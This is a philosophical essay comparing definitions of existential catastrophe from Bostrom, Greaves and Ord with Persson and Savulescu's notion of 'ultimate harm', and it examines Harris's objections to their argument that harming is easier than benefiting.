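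Greaves takes the probabilities that someone's evidence supports and works out what they become on the supposition that the event happens. Watching for a sudden drop in expectations wouldn't be enough, even with evidential probabilities, because extinction would leave nobody to revise their expectations, and a tyranny could be permanent while everyone reasonably hoped it would end. There are two ways to make the supposition, and they can give different results.

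### Bad news and bad events

In the case she calls Secret lock-in, a dictatorship takes over the world and, thanks to powerful AI, can never be overthrown. Only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else supports a resistance movement and reasonably expects it to win. Then they find out the truth. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened at the takeover, not at the discovery.

Suppose the discovery would come from leaked documents, and imagine 1,000 possible histories that fit the public's evidence equally well. (The numbers are invented.)

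| | Documents come to light | No documents come to light |
|---|---|---|
| The regime is permanent | 100 | 100 |
| The regime can fall | 8 | 792 |

In the eight histories at the bottom left, the documents are forgeries. The regime is permanent in 200 of the 1,000 histories. If a permanent regime is worth 0 and any other future is worth 100, the expected value before the leak is 80.

The usual way to suppose that the leak happens is to condition on it, which means discarding every history without documents and keeping the other 108. The regime is permanent in 100 of those, or about 93 per cent, so expected value drops from 80 to about 7. That is a loss of roughly 91 per cent, so by this method the leak itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

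Imaging instead keeps every history. We change each history without documents just enough that documents come to light, leaving alone everything the leak doesn't cause. The 100 histories at the top right move to the top left, and the 792 at the bottom right move to the bottom left, where the documents are forgeries. Because leaking a document doesn't make a regime permanent, the regime is still permanent in 200 of the 1,000 histories and expected value is still 80. If the news made the resistance give up, imaging would include that effect.

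Imaging gives the right result for the takeover if it starts from the evidence people had beforehand. Changing a free history into one where the dictator wins ruins its prospects, so the takeover counts as a catastrophe. If a history could have continued in several ways after the change, imaging divides that history's probability among the possible continuations according to their chances.

Greaves doesn't think conditioning would lead anyone to waste money here, because people probably couldn't make the bad discovery less likely without also giving up their chance of good news. But she still prefers a definition that separates learning of a catastrophe from suffering one.

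Greaves's approach has trouble with catastrophes that have already happened. If a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the evidence available in 2023 already includes it. Supposing that it happened adds nothing to that evidence, so judged by that evidence, it wasn't a catastrophe. One answer is to use the evidence people had before it happened. Greaves also points out that philosophers of science have a similar puzzle about how a long-known fact can support a new theory, and she expects a solution to that puzzle to work here.

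Objective chances would avoid this difficulty, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord had them in mind. A secret tyranny can have a nearly 100 per cent chance of lasting even when nobody suspects it. But if the basic laws of physics are deterministic, whatever happens had a probability of 1 all along, and no event ever changes the chances. We would then need the kind of chances we use to describe coins or governments, as President Kennedy did when he put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". However, chemistry, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels, and it is unclear which level's chances the definition should use. For this reason, Greaves leans slightly towards evidential probabilities.

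### Ord's definition and the word "potential"

The best-known recent definition comes from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition doesn't mention expected value. Ord also drops Bostrom's separate mention of extinction, because extinction destroys potential anyway. He too uses "humanity" to mean something broader than Homo sapiens.

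Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's explanation that the destruction of our potential need not be complete. Minor kinds of flourishing or "some remote chance of recovery" may survive, as long as very little of our potential remains. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague and doesn't specify exactly how the possible futures determine our potential. Greaves tries three ways of specifying this.

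Humanity's potential might be defined as the value of the best future still possible. Almost nothing could then reduce it, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble everyone atom by atom. The definition has a more serious problem with a dictatorship that has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, so by this measure humanity has lost hardly anything, even though it now has little chance of reaching that future.

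To explain what is wrong in that case, we have to say that bad futures have become much more likely and good ones much less likely. Greaves argues that once we weigh futures by their probabilities, we are using expected value again. She therefore thinks "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value, and she would rather leave the word out.

A third reading defines potential as the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. Greaves rejects it because many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes precisely because people won't follow the best course. A world dictatorship, for example, would look harmless if we assumed that everyone, including the dictator, would behave as well as possible.

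Her objection is good, but Convergence Analysis distinguishes destroying our potential from keeping it and never using it well, and people who want that distinction need something like the reading she rejects. Judged by expected value, the case Bostrom left open depends on how likely the society is to keep choosing stagnation, and its freedom is irrelevant.

Slow decline is also awkward for her definition. Suppose a society makes a hundred small decisions and each destroys 2 per cent of the remaining expected value. By the end about 87 per cent of the original value has gone, although no single decision came near either threshold. We could treat the whole decline as one long event, which would fit Ord's view that a catastrophe may be slow and need not look catastrophic. He compares a civilisation that irrevocably gives up technological progress to parents who don't educate their child. The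 child may not suffer now, but the long-term harm may already be unavoidable.

Other critics object that what counts as "potential" depends too much on the writer's own taste. *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2022) observes that European intellectuals 800 years ago would have described human potential quite differently. It prefers to define existential risks as risks of a breakdown so severe that survivors can barely meet their basic needs. This definition is easier to check, but it would exclude a permanent tyranny that fed everyone and might include a collapse followed by full recovery. In the same issue, Johannes Kattan defends some vagueness, arguing that a more definite account of our potential would dictate to society what it should want.

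### Does the loss have to be permanent?

A definition based only on expected value also covers a very odd case. Suppose a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in unrelieved torture and leave no descendants, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, this is as bad as extinction, even though it is temporary. Nobody expects this to happen, and Greaves suggests that we may want to exclude it to keep the term focused on dangers people actually face. Her preferred definition therefore counts an event only if it destroys much of humanity's expected value and the loss is permanent. She calculates the loss using evidential probabilities and imaging.

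Adding "permanent" narrows the definition by describing the real cases more closely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition, one that doesn't mention value, might have advantages, for instance in scientific settings that discourage talk of values. She is unconvinced, and the only purely descriptive definitions she knows of are those that cover only extinction.

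### A tyranny that falls after fifty years

Suppose a tyranny takes over the world without warning. On the best evidence, it has a 90 per cent chance of being permanent. Fifty years later it falls, and humanity goes on to a long, good future. Was the takeover an existential catastrophe?

If a good future is worth 100, and permanent tyranny and immediate extinction are both worth 0, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. This calculation leaves out the fifty bad years for now, because they hardly matter beside a future of millions of years.

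| Definition | Verdict on the takeover |
|---|---|
| Extinction, of the species or of Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life | No, people survived |
| Value actually lost | No, humanity kept nearly all of it |
| Bostrom's permanent destruction of potential | No in hindsight, though nobody could have known |
| Ord's destruction of potential | Unclear, because a 10 per cent chance of recovery may not be "remote" |
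| Potential as the best possible future | No, the best future was still possible |
| Potential if humanity acts as well as it can | No, since acting well would include ending the tyranny |
| Expected value, 50 per cent threshold | Yes |
| Expected value, 90 per cent threshold | Just short, since the loss must exceed 90 per cent |

The takeover meets the higher threshold once we count the fifty years we ignored. If those years lower the value of the eventual future from 100 to 99.9, the expected loss rises to 90.01 per cent. The assumption that life under the tyranny is worth nothing matters much more. If a permanent tyranny were worth 10, the expected value after the takeover would be 19, and the loss would be only 81 per cent.

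If the 90 per cent figure is the objective chance, a definition based on objective chances has the same results as one based on evidence. If the regime had a hidden weakness that made its fall very likely from the start, the takeover was a catastrophe under the evidence-based definition but not under the chance-based one.

Greaves's preferred definition depends on what "permanent" means. If it means that humanity never gets the value back, this tyranny doesn't qualify, which is the same problem that led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to abandon Bostrom's wording. One of her footnotes points to a better reading, in which a loss is permanent if, for every later date, the event has removed a large fraction of the value to be expected from that date onwards. On the evidence available at the takeover, this is true for every date, so the takeover counts at the 50 per cent threshold even though the regime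 later fell. The fall is then a separate stroke of enormous good luck, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe.

It hardly matters which side is right to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing the takeover, because the expected loss is 90 per cent of expected value either way. One side judges the takeover by outcomes and counts it as a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything, while the other judges it by prospects and counts it as a certain loss of 90 per cent of expected value.

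The choice between judging by outcomes and judging by prospects does matter to someone who only counts catastrophes. Suppose we could protect the resistance's radio network and so reduce the chance that a takeover would be permanent from 90 to 60 per cent. Judged by outcomes, a takeover would be much less likely to be a catastrophe. Judged by prospects, it would still be one, because it would destroy 60 per cent of expected value, which is above the 50 per cent threshold. Protecting the network is worth 30 points on our scale, but someone who only counted catastrophes judged by prospects would give it no value.

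### Moving or removing the threshold

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the latest challenge, questions the threshold itself. It accepts that catastrophes other than extinction matter but asks why only drastic losses should. In its main example, a strong world government would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make all of future civilisation 5 per cent worse. On our scale, refusing the government leaves an expected value of 99 and accepting it leaves 95. A 5 per cent loss isn't an existential catastrophe on any of the definitions above, yet here it outweighs a 1 per cent risk of one. The paper proposes a wider category of "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is one five-hundredth of Greaves's lower one.

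A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, doubts that middling losses are common. They suspect that most things that could become locked in and keep us from the best futures would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we might have had. If so, these would already count as existential catastrophes, and few cases would fall outside the old threshold. But the commenter offers this as an intuition, and concedes the example of a universe split evenly between good and bad uses, which would lose about half of that value.

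Other writers prefer to divide the concept rather than widen it. *Democratising Risk* argues that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral assumptions, and recommends studying catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of human existence. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, keeps Bostrom's definition but considers only scenarios relevant to extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human influence as separate possible outcomes of AI, each with its own probability, so that evidence of serious harm isn't mistaken for evidence that everyone will die.

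Defining separate endpoints makes it easier to see what a forecast is about. But we still need a common measure, such as expected value, to compare a small chance of extinction with a larger chance of permanent powerlessness.

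## Ultimate harm and the argument that harming is easier than benefiting

For Persson and Savulescu, an act causes ultimate harm if it makes worthwhile life on this planet forever impossible. They set no threshold for ultimate harm and did not define it by expected value. They used the idea in an argument about science and human nature. Their critic John Harris mainly criticized one premise of that argument, that people can do harm much more easily than they can do good.

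### Where the term comes from

Critics usually cite Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement, which already expresses the fear of ultimate harm. They end it with C. S. Lewis's stories for children, in which a magic word kills everyone in the world except the person who speaks it, and warn that nanotechnology or biotechnology may soon give us the equivalent of such a word. But in a footnote to their 2011 article, Persson and Savulescu credit the term "ultimate harm" to a different paper, "The Turn for Ultimate Harm", a reply to the Harvard ethicist Elizabeth Fenton that appeared online in February 2011.

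Persson and Savulescu give the example of a superpower that uses its nuclear weapons to kill all sentient life, meaning everything that can feel. They argue that if such life is worthwhile, the harm would be colossal, because it might otherwise have gone on for millennia. The example illustrates the definition of ultimate harm well, but they give no evidence that a nuclear war could kill all sentient life, which they state as a fact. This is doubtful, since the war would have to kill the fish in the deep sea as well as the people.

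Persson and Savulescu don't always describe ultimate harm in the same way. In 2011 they warned that many more people would gain the power to "destroy life on Earth", but their definition of ultimate harm mentions only worthwhile life. In a 2012 article drawn from their book, they write that humans can put an end to "all higher life", and later that humans have the tools to end "worthwhile life".

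Ultimate harm can be defined as destroying all life on Earth or as ending all worthwhile life. If every animal died and the bacteria survived, there would still be life, but none of it could be good or bad for the creature living it. People could hardly kill every microbe even if they tried, so ultimate harm is barely possible under the first definition. Ending worthwhile life is easier, although we then have to decide whose lives count. Persson and Savulescu chose the second definition, which is also the only one that could plausibly cover climate change.

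### The argument of 2008

The 2008 paper summarised its case in five claims, which *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* quotes in full. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. People can cause great harm much more easily than they can benefit others to the same extent.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or even single individuals to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons.
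3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are immoral enough to want to do this, a population as large as the Earth's is bound to contain some, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement on the scale needed to ensure safety isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, because it makes the misuse of ever more effective weapons likelier, and cognitive enhancement adds to this until effective moral enhancement arrives.

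Few people in this debate dispute that small groups are becoming more dangerous. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia making much the same point.

The claim about large populations follows mostly from arithmetic. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they had the means, and that each person decides independently. If a million people have the means, the chance that at least one releases the virus is about 10 per cent. The chance rises to 63 per cent with ten million people and to over 99.99 per cent with a hundred million.

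If moral enhancement made such people ten times rarer, the chance of a release would still be 63 per cent with a hundred million people able to make the virus. Harris complains that Persson and Savulescu talk of eliminating the risk when even universal moral enhancement would only reduce malevolence, and these numbers support him. But a reduction could be worth having early on, since with a million people able to make the virus it would cut the chance from about 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

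One might also doubt that the people to fear are those with too little morality. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017) argues that moral bioenhancement could appreciably worsen the threat from certain kinds of malicious people. Someone who kills for a cause may already have plenty of moral motivation, and more of it wouldn't correct a false belief about who deserves to die.

The conclusion that scientific progress is "in one respect" for the worse is much weaker than it sounds, since the same is true of a drug that cures cancer and causes headaches. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that they hadn't tried to settle whether the good sides of scientific progress outweigh the bad. Many readers didn't believe them. Fenton, whom Harris quotes, found it difficult not to infer from their pessimism that "we should try to slow scientific progress". Harris calls their disclaimer disingenuous,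 because the same paper says a very few malevolent people would be enough to create an "unacceptable" increase in risk. Persson and Savulescu reply that he is reading them uncharitably. That is a fair reply to the charge that they opposed science, but people normally call a risk unacceptable when they think the benefits don't justify it.

The modest conclusion doesn't depend on the claim that harming is easier than benefiting. If science puts terrible weapons in more hands and some of their owners will use them, that is a bad thing about science, however easy it is to do good. The claim matters when we ask whether the good that science does makes up for the danger.

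In their reply to Fenton, Persson and Savulescu speculated that technological development became worse all things considered about half a century earlier, when people gained the means of causing ultimate harm, and that this holds for as long as humanity can't handle those means responsibly. They defended this by giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe. Savulescu and Persson wrote more cautiously in 2012 that after the atomic bomb, continued progress was "no longer clearly to the overall advantage of humanity". Both claims depend on how the power to harm compares with the power to help.

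### Drivers, crowds and vaccines

Persson and Savulescu observe that most of their readers have access to a car and live somewhere crowded. On any day they drive, these readers could kill a number of people by ploughing into a crowd. Very few have ever had the chance to save that many in a day, because they can do so only when many lives are in danger and they are able to remove the danger. Persson and Savulescu's example in 2008 was the Virginia Tech shootings, in which a gunman killed 32 people within a couple of minutes. They claimed that one can almost never save 32 lives in the same time.

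Harris calls this "manifestly absurd". Anyone who notices a fire in a school and raises the alarm may save more than 32 people. In December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit, jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb and probably saved all 290 people on board. A nurse could give polio vaccine on sugar lumps to a queue of 32 children in about the time the killings took. Harris answers the objection that the vaccine took years to develop by pointing out that the semi-automatic handgun took centuries.

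Persson and Savulescu's claim is about how often an ordinary person gets the opportunity for such a rescue, and they never denied that such rescues happen. Schuringa could be a hero only because somebody else had brought a bomb. Giving children polio vaccine on sugar lumps doesn't depend on an emergency, but 32 doses don't save 32 lives, since most of the children would not have died of polio without them.

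Charity is a harder case for them, and they raise it themselves. They cite an estimate that most people in rich countries could fairly easily save 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies. They answer that this is possible only because of enormous global inequality, and because many other people have already built the agencies, so the donor can't take all the credit. They add that laws and security measures restrain pilots, doctors and chefs, who could otherwise kill hundreds of people. For a fair comparison, they think we should imagine a world without those restraints, in which "harm agencies" offered cheap ways of killing.

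But nobody lives in that world, and the claim was that harming is easier for people as they are now. Someone in a rich country who wanted to kill 1,350 people would find it much harder than setting up a monthly donation. So I think the donor is a counterexample at this scale, but stops being one as the numbers grow. No ordinary donor can save a billion people, whereas a single engineered virus might kill that many, and the largest harms are the ones that matter to an argument about ultimate harm.

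Harris's best example is smallpox. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease threatened 60 per cent of the world's population and killed one victim in four. Eradication protects everyone who would otherwise have caught the disease, this year and in every year after. Harris thinks a permanent measure like this is unlikely to save fewer lives than the disease had taken.

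Persson and Savulescu reply that the campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, however badly run. People who released a modified smallpox virus in every major airport could start a global epidemic much sooner. They would also need less medical knowledge. English settlers spread the disease among Aboriginal Australians and American Indians by handing out infected blankets, while protecting people required a vaccine.

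Harris compares the size of benefits and harms, while Persson and Savulescu compare how easy they are to bring about. By Persson and Savulescu's figure, smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, an average of 3 million a year. At that rate, eradication saves 300 million lives every century for as long as it lasts, so Harris is right that a benefit can be as large as some of the worst harms in history. But eradication was much harder to bring about than such harms. It took the whole world a decade, and a single release of the virus, which Russia and the United States still store, could undo it.

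Even if protecting people from smallpox were as easy as infecting them, a killer could choose another weapon. The examples they gave in 2011 are less convincing now. They mention Ebola, for which the US military had a vaccine that worked in monkeys if given within thirty minutes of exposure, but regulators licensed a vaccine for people in 2019. They also imagine terrorists with stolen plutonium setting off dirty bombs in twenty huge cities. These bombs scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so they would kill far fewer people than nuclear explosions. The general point still holds, because defenders have to think of every method that works and an attacker needs only one.

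### The house of cards

To explain why harming is easier than benefiting, Persson and Savulescu compare a person's life to a house of cards. Countless conditions must hold for someone to stay alive, and removing any one of them is enough to kill her.

They conclude from this that, in practice, there are many more ways to break a working system than to keep it working. They also conclude that killing a person does more harm than saving her at the same moment does good, even if the two acts are equally easy. Someone who kills a woman takes away all the good her future would have held, but someone who saves her life supplies only one of the many conditions for that good, so he can't take credit for all of it.

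The practical point is convincing, but the point about size conflicts with their own definition. They define benefiting somebody as acting so that she becomes better off than she would have been without the action. Suppose a woman is drowning and would live forty more good years if someone pulled her out. By this definition, rescuing her is a benefit of forty years, since she would otherwise have none of them. If she were safe on the bank and someone shot her, the harm would also be forty years. In both cases, her future depends on many other conditions. The rescuer may therefore deserve less of the credit for her later happiness, but the benefit to her is no smaller.

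Persson and Savulescu count only actions as benefits. If merely not harming people also counted, benefiting them would be very easy, since people go most of the day without harming anyone. They needed this definition to answer another objection from Harris, who argued that their case relies on a moral distinction between acts and omissions that Savulescu, at least, rejects. The definition leaves open whether letting someone die is as bad as killing her, so their reply to Harris works on this point.

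More recently, Persson and Savulescu (2024) defended the asymmetry in *On the prospects of longtermism* against the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill argues that the best futures are much more likely than the worst ones because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept his claim about motives but deny that it supports his optimism, because people mostly harm others as a means to something else, as a side effect or by mistake. For example, a government may start a nuclear war to gain power without wanting anyone to suffer. If a system can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right, the unintended effects of people's actions will tend to be bad.

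They add that losses last longer than gains, because a good life takes food, shelter, medicine and constant effort to sustain, whereas death is permanent. Suffering may also be more intense than happiness. MacAskill thinks the worst experiences are much worse than the best ones are good, and concedes that this gives grounds for pessimism.

The argument assumes that the lives in question are worth living. Persson and Savulescu accept that in a hellish world the asymmetry would be reversed, and someone who painlessly ended all sentient life might do an enormous amount of good very easily. So the asymmetry is between destroying things and keeping them going, and it makes harming easier than benefiting only where what exists is good.

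### Killing the man with the doomsday machine

The asymmetry between harming and benefiting looks greatest at the largest scale. According to Persson and Savulescu, a human agent could cause ultimate harm, but none could provide an ultimate benefit, which would mean ensuring that worthwhile life lasts forever.

Harris argues that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, somebody can save it just as quickly by killing him the moment before. Persson and Savulescu reply that the rescuer has not ensured the world's safety, because another madman may have to be stopped tomorrow, or an asteroid diverted. They add that Harris himself says there is "no such thing as *ensuring* safety", though he meant it as a criticism of their hopes for moral enhancement.

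Harris is right about the size of the benefit. The madman can destroy only the future that would otherwise have happened, and the person who stops him saves exactly that future. If a second madman were certain to destroy the world the next day, killing the first would save only the one day he would have taken away. Neither the harm nor the benefit depends on a guarantee that life will last forever.

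Persson and Savulescu are right that the rescue has to be repeated. If one would-be destroyer appears every year and the defenders stop each one with 99 per cent reliability, the chance that they succeed for a hundred years running is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The attackers need to succeed only once. This asymmetry is weaker than the one Persson and Savulescu claim, but it is enough for their purposes because it explains why a long record of successful defence does not prove safety.

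### Incompetence as well as malice

Harris also objects that wicked people are only part of the problem. A kind but careless biologist might release the same virus as a terrorist. Harris quotes Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots, and "just one could be too many". He also cites the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

This doesn't logically refute the 2008 argument. Persson and Savulescu accept the point, and say they concentrated on malevolence because they were making a case for moral enhancement. They claimed that the danger will remain unless people become morally better, which means that moral improvement is necessary, but they never claimed it was sufficient.

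The objection still matters for priorities, because if careless people are as dangerous as malicious ones, making everybody kinder would leave about half the danger in place, and making people more competent might do as much good. Harris thinks cognitive enhancement would help make people more competent. Persson and Savulescu have since moved partway towards his view. Accidents are central to their 2024 argument, in which "a simple mistake" with weapons of mass destruction might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They now suggest that cognitive enhancement may also be necessary, so that people can predict the consequences of their actions more accurately.

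Harris's remaining complaint is that while the world waits for moral enhancement, people die every day of things that faster science might have prevented. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that delaying cognitive enhancement also threatens the development of moral enhancement itself. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, had likewise pointed out that accelerated science could be what makes dramatic moral enhancement possible. This is a strong objection to putting cognitive enhancement on hold, but it has much less force against the position Persson and Savulescu say they hold, which is that both kinds of research should go on together.

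### Harm without malice

Ultimate harm can happen without anyone wanting it. In *A Brief Argument for Moral Enhancement*, Persson (2012) names two ways in which people could end worthwhile life: using weapons of mass destruction, or catastrophically changing the climate and the environment. A climate catastrophe would be the work of billions of people, most of whom wish nobody any harm. It also fits awkwardly with a definition of ultimate harm that refers to "an act", and some later writers refer instead to an event or a series of events.

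Savulescu and Persson connect this danger to the same asymmetry. They argue that moral feelings developed in groups of no more than about 150 people, mainly to stop members from hurting one another. We therefore feel worse about causing harm than about failing to help, and we feel less responsible when our contribution is a tiny part of what many people do. These feelings do very little to protect a stranger who will suffer from a drought in eighty years because of what a billion drivers did.

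The standard model of the problem is the tragedy of the commons. Suppose a hundred herdsmen share a pasture and each can add one cow. The cow earns its owner 1 unit and does 2 units of damage to the grass, shared equally among all the herdsmen. The owner bears only 0.02 units of that damage, so he gains 0.98 by adding the cow, whatever the others do. If all hundred do it, each gains 1 and loses 2. A purely selfish herdsman would add the cow even if he trusted all the others not to. A herdsman with some concern for his neighbours might hold back, provided he trusted enough of them to do the same.

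Savulescu and Persson think both concern and trust shrink as the group grows. In a larger group, it is also harder to catch people who benefit from others' restraint but show none themselves, and harder to shame someone whose own share of the damage is imperceptible. Climate change adds further excuses. People can doubt whether the warming will be two degrees or four, the worst effects will come after most of today's adults have died, and poor countries will suffer most from rich countries' emissions.

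The jury theorem gives a mathematical reason to hope that voters could solve the problem anyway. If each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the better of two policies, the majority will choose it about 98 per cent of the time. But Savulescu and Persson point out that the theorem also works in reverse. If a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's chance to 49 per cent, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. With millions of voters, the result is even more extreme. The calculation assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they watch the same news and share the same interests, so both the hope and the fear are less well founded than the percentages suggest.

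It is less clear how climate change would make worthwhile life impossible forever. A world four degrees warmer could be terrible for billions of people and still contain many good lives. Savulescu and Persson's most plausible answer is that scarce resources would make wars more likely, and that countries would fight them with weapons of mass destruction. Indifference to climate change would then create the conditions for war, but the weapons would cause the ultimate harm, so someone who doubts that a nuclear war could end all worthwhile life has the same reason to doubt this explanation.

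Later writers have stretched the category further. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* distinguishes routes to ultimate harm that people created to be destructive, such as nuclear and biological weapons, from those that stem from apathy about changing our behaviour. It puts climate change, antibiotic resistance and the spread of diseases from animals to humans in the second group. Antibiotic resistance could kill a great many people, but it could hardly amount to ultimate harm on its own, because nobody had antibiotics before the twentieth century and plenty of people still had lives worth living.

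Indifference may also be only part of the explanation. Coyne (2018) argues in *An Unfit Future* that the ecological crisis is more complex than Persson and Savulescu suppose. He says he rarely sees the harm his own purchases do, because the factories pollute somewhere else and his rubbish goes to a distant landfill. Similarly, he argues that the likelihood of nuclear weapons being used depends on the military systems around them as well as on the character of whoever is in charge. A person who would care about the damage if she saw it may need to know where her rubbish goes and have somewhere better to send it, but she doesn't obviously need stronger moral motives.

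## Where existential catastrophe and ultimate harm come apart

An existential risk is something that might happen, whereas ultimate harm is an outcome. Persson and Savulescu make this distinction when they write of "the risk of Ultimate Harm", which corresponds to existential risk, while ultimate harm corresponds to existential catastrophe. A laboratory that stores a deadly virus for fifty years without an accident may have posed an existential risk the whole time, but it has caused neither an existential catastrophe nor ultimate harm.

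Rakić and Ćirković (2016) match the terms in this way in a footnote to *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*. They equate ultimate harm with the adverse outcome of "some existential risks" and set aside the finer differences as irrelevant to their purposes. That is reasonable in a paper about preventing both, but it isn't exactly right, because some cases of ultimate harm are not existential catastrophes.

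### Potential and worthwhile life

Bostrom is concerned with the potential of humanity, including any successors. Greaves singles out humans because they have a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals, and because they alone have any realistic prospect of settling other parts of the universe. She thinks it plausible that human extinction would therefore be far worse than the extinction of any other species. But the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Toby Ord's remark that his focus on humanity "is not supposed to exclude" the value of other animals and the environment. Their fate can make an existential catastrophe better or worse, but it doesn't determine whether one has happened.

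A worthwhile life need not be human. Persson and Savulescu introduced ultimate harm in 2011 with the example of killing all sentient life. In their 2024 article on longtermism, they consider only human beings, for simplicity, but they hold that animals count morally, and they share MacAskill's "fairly pessimistic" view of how animals' lives go overall. Even if most of those lives are bad, some may be good, and one species with good lives is enough to keep worthwhile life possible.

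The concepts also differ in which places they cover. Greaves counts a good future on another planet as no worse than one here, whereas ultimate harm concerns only "this planet", perhaps just because nobody can yet live permanently anywhere else.

Existential catastrophe and ultimate harm differ most in their standard of comparison. Bostrom compares humanity's future with what it could have been, while Persson and Savulescu compare life with non-existence. A gifted young pianist who loses her hands may, by Bostrom's standard, lose most of what she could have become. She may still be glad to be alive, and by Persson and Savulescu's standard she still has something well worth having.

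Some people think no life is worthwhile, in the sense of being better than never existing. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* quotes the philosopher David Benatar, who claims that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". Benatar would extend this to all conscious life. If they are right, nobody could ever cause ultimate harm, because there is no worthwhile life to make impossible. Human extinction next year would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because he counts premature extinction whether or not it is bad.

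### The same cases under both definitions

The table applies Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe, with Greaves's refinements, and Persson and Savulescu's definition of ultimate harm. Verdicts marked "inferred" are based on the wording of a definition, not on anything these writers say about the case.

| Case | Existential catastrophe? | Ultimate harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and other animals flourish | Yes, because humanity has ended prematurely | No, because some animals have good lives (inferred) |
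| Earth becomes lifeless after settlements elsewhere can sustain themselves | No, if the settlers' prospects are comparably good | Yes, because only this planet counts (inferred) |
| A comfortable civilisation never advances | Yes, as a form of permanent stagnation | No, because people have good lives (inferred) |
| A permanent tyranny makes lives barely worth living | Yes, because most of the possible value is lost | No, because the lives are still better than non-existence (inferred) |
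| A permanent tyranny makes its subjects' lives not worth living | Yes, because most of the possible value is lost | Only if nobody else has a good life, including rulers and animals (inferred) |
| Civilisation collapses and fully recovers | No, because the loss isn't permanent | No, because worthwhile life is still possible (inferred) |
| Civilisation collapses to subsistence and never recovers | Yes, because humanity has lost most of its potential | No, if some of the survivors have good lives (inferred) |
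| A huge asteroid kills everyone | Yes, whatever the cause | Only if no creature with a good life survives or evolves later (inferred) |
| Machines without experience replace people | Yes, unless they create many other beings with good lives | Only if they also leave no room for such beings or for animals with good lives (inferred) |

An asteroid could destroy humanity without causing ultimate harm. Rakić and Ćirković write that an asteroid 20 kilometres across would certainly destroy humanity, while one of 2 kilometres would devastate a continent and change the climate but leave the planet habitable. They compare the moral difference to that between death and a common cold. But even the larger impact would not cause ultimate harm if any animals with good lives survived it. Birds and mammals survived the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs, which was about 10 kilometres across. Even if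 an impact killed every creature that can feel, others might evolve, since the Earth may stay habitable for roughly another billion years.

If animals count, people can hardly cause ultimate harm with any weapon they now have, so the concept leaves out the disasters Persson and Savulescu fear. They could avoid this by counting only human lives, but the concept would then leave out some of what they value. Ultimate harm would also come much closer to human extinction, and the extinction of humans would count as ultimate harm even if animals flourished afterward.

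An asteroid impact isn't anybody's act, so it can cause ultimate harm only under the later wording, which covers events as well as acts. Rakić and Ćirković take that wording from a 2014 reply by Persson and Savulescu.

Whether a permanent tyranny counts as ultimate harm depends largely on what "impossible" means. If the dictator and his friends enjoy their lives, worthwhile life is clearly still possible. But suppose the rulers are miserable too, no animals are left, and the regime could give everyone a decent life tomorrow but never will. It is then unclear whether worthwhile life is impossible, or possible but never going to happen. Bostrom's definition raises a similar doubt about the comfortable civilisation, which may have lost its potential or only left it unused.

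The claim that a barely tolerable tyranny is an existential catastrophe also depends on an assumption about population size. One of Greaves's examples is a regime under which most future people have very low welfare. Suppose this regime also made the future population a hundred times larger but cut each person's welfare to a hundredth of what it would have been. Total welfare would be unchanged, so a totalist who applied Greaves's expected-value test would have to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt totalism, or to measure humanity's potential by something besides total welfare.

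Recovery from a collapse isn't always clear-cut either. Persson and Savulescu (2024) warn that survivors might fight over scarce resources and undo whatever they had rebuilt, so that average well-being never came near its former level. Such a partial recovery could well be an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't be ultimate harm as long as some lives remained good.

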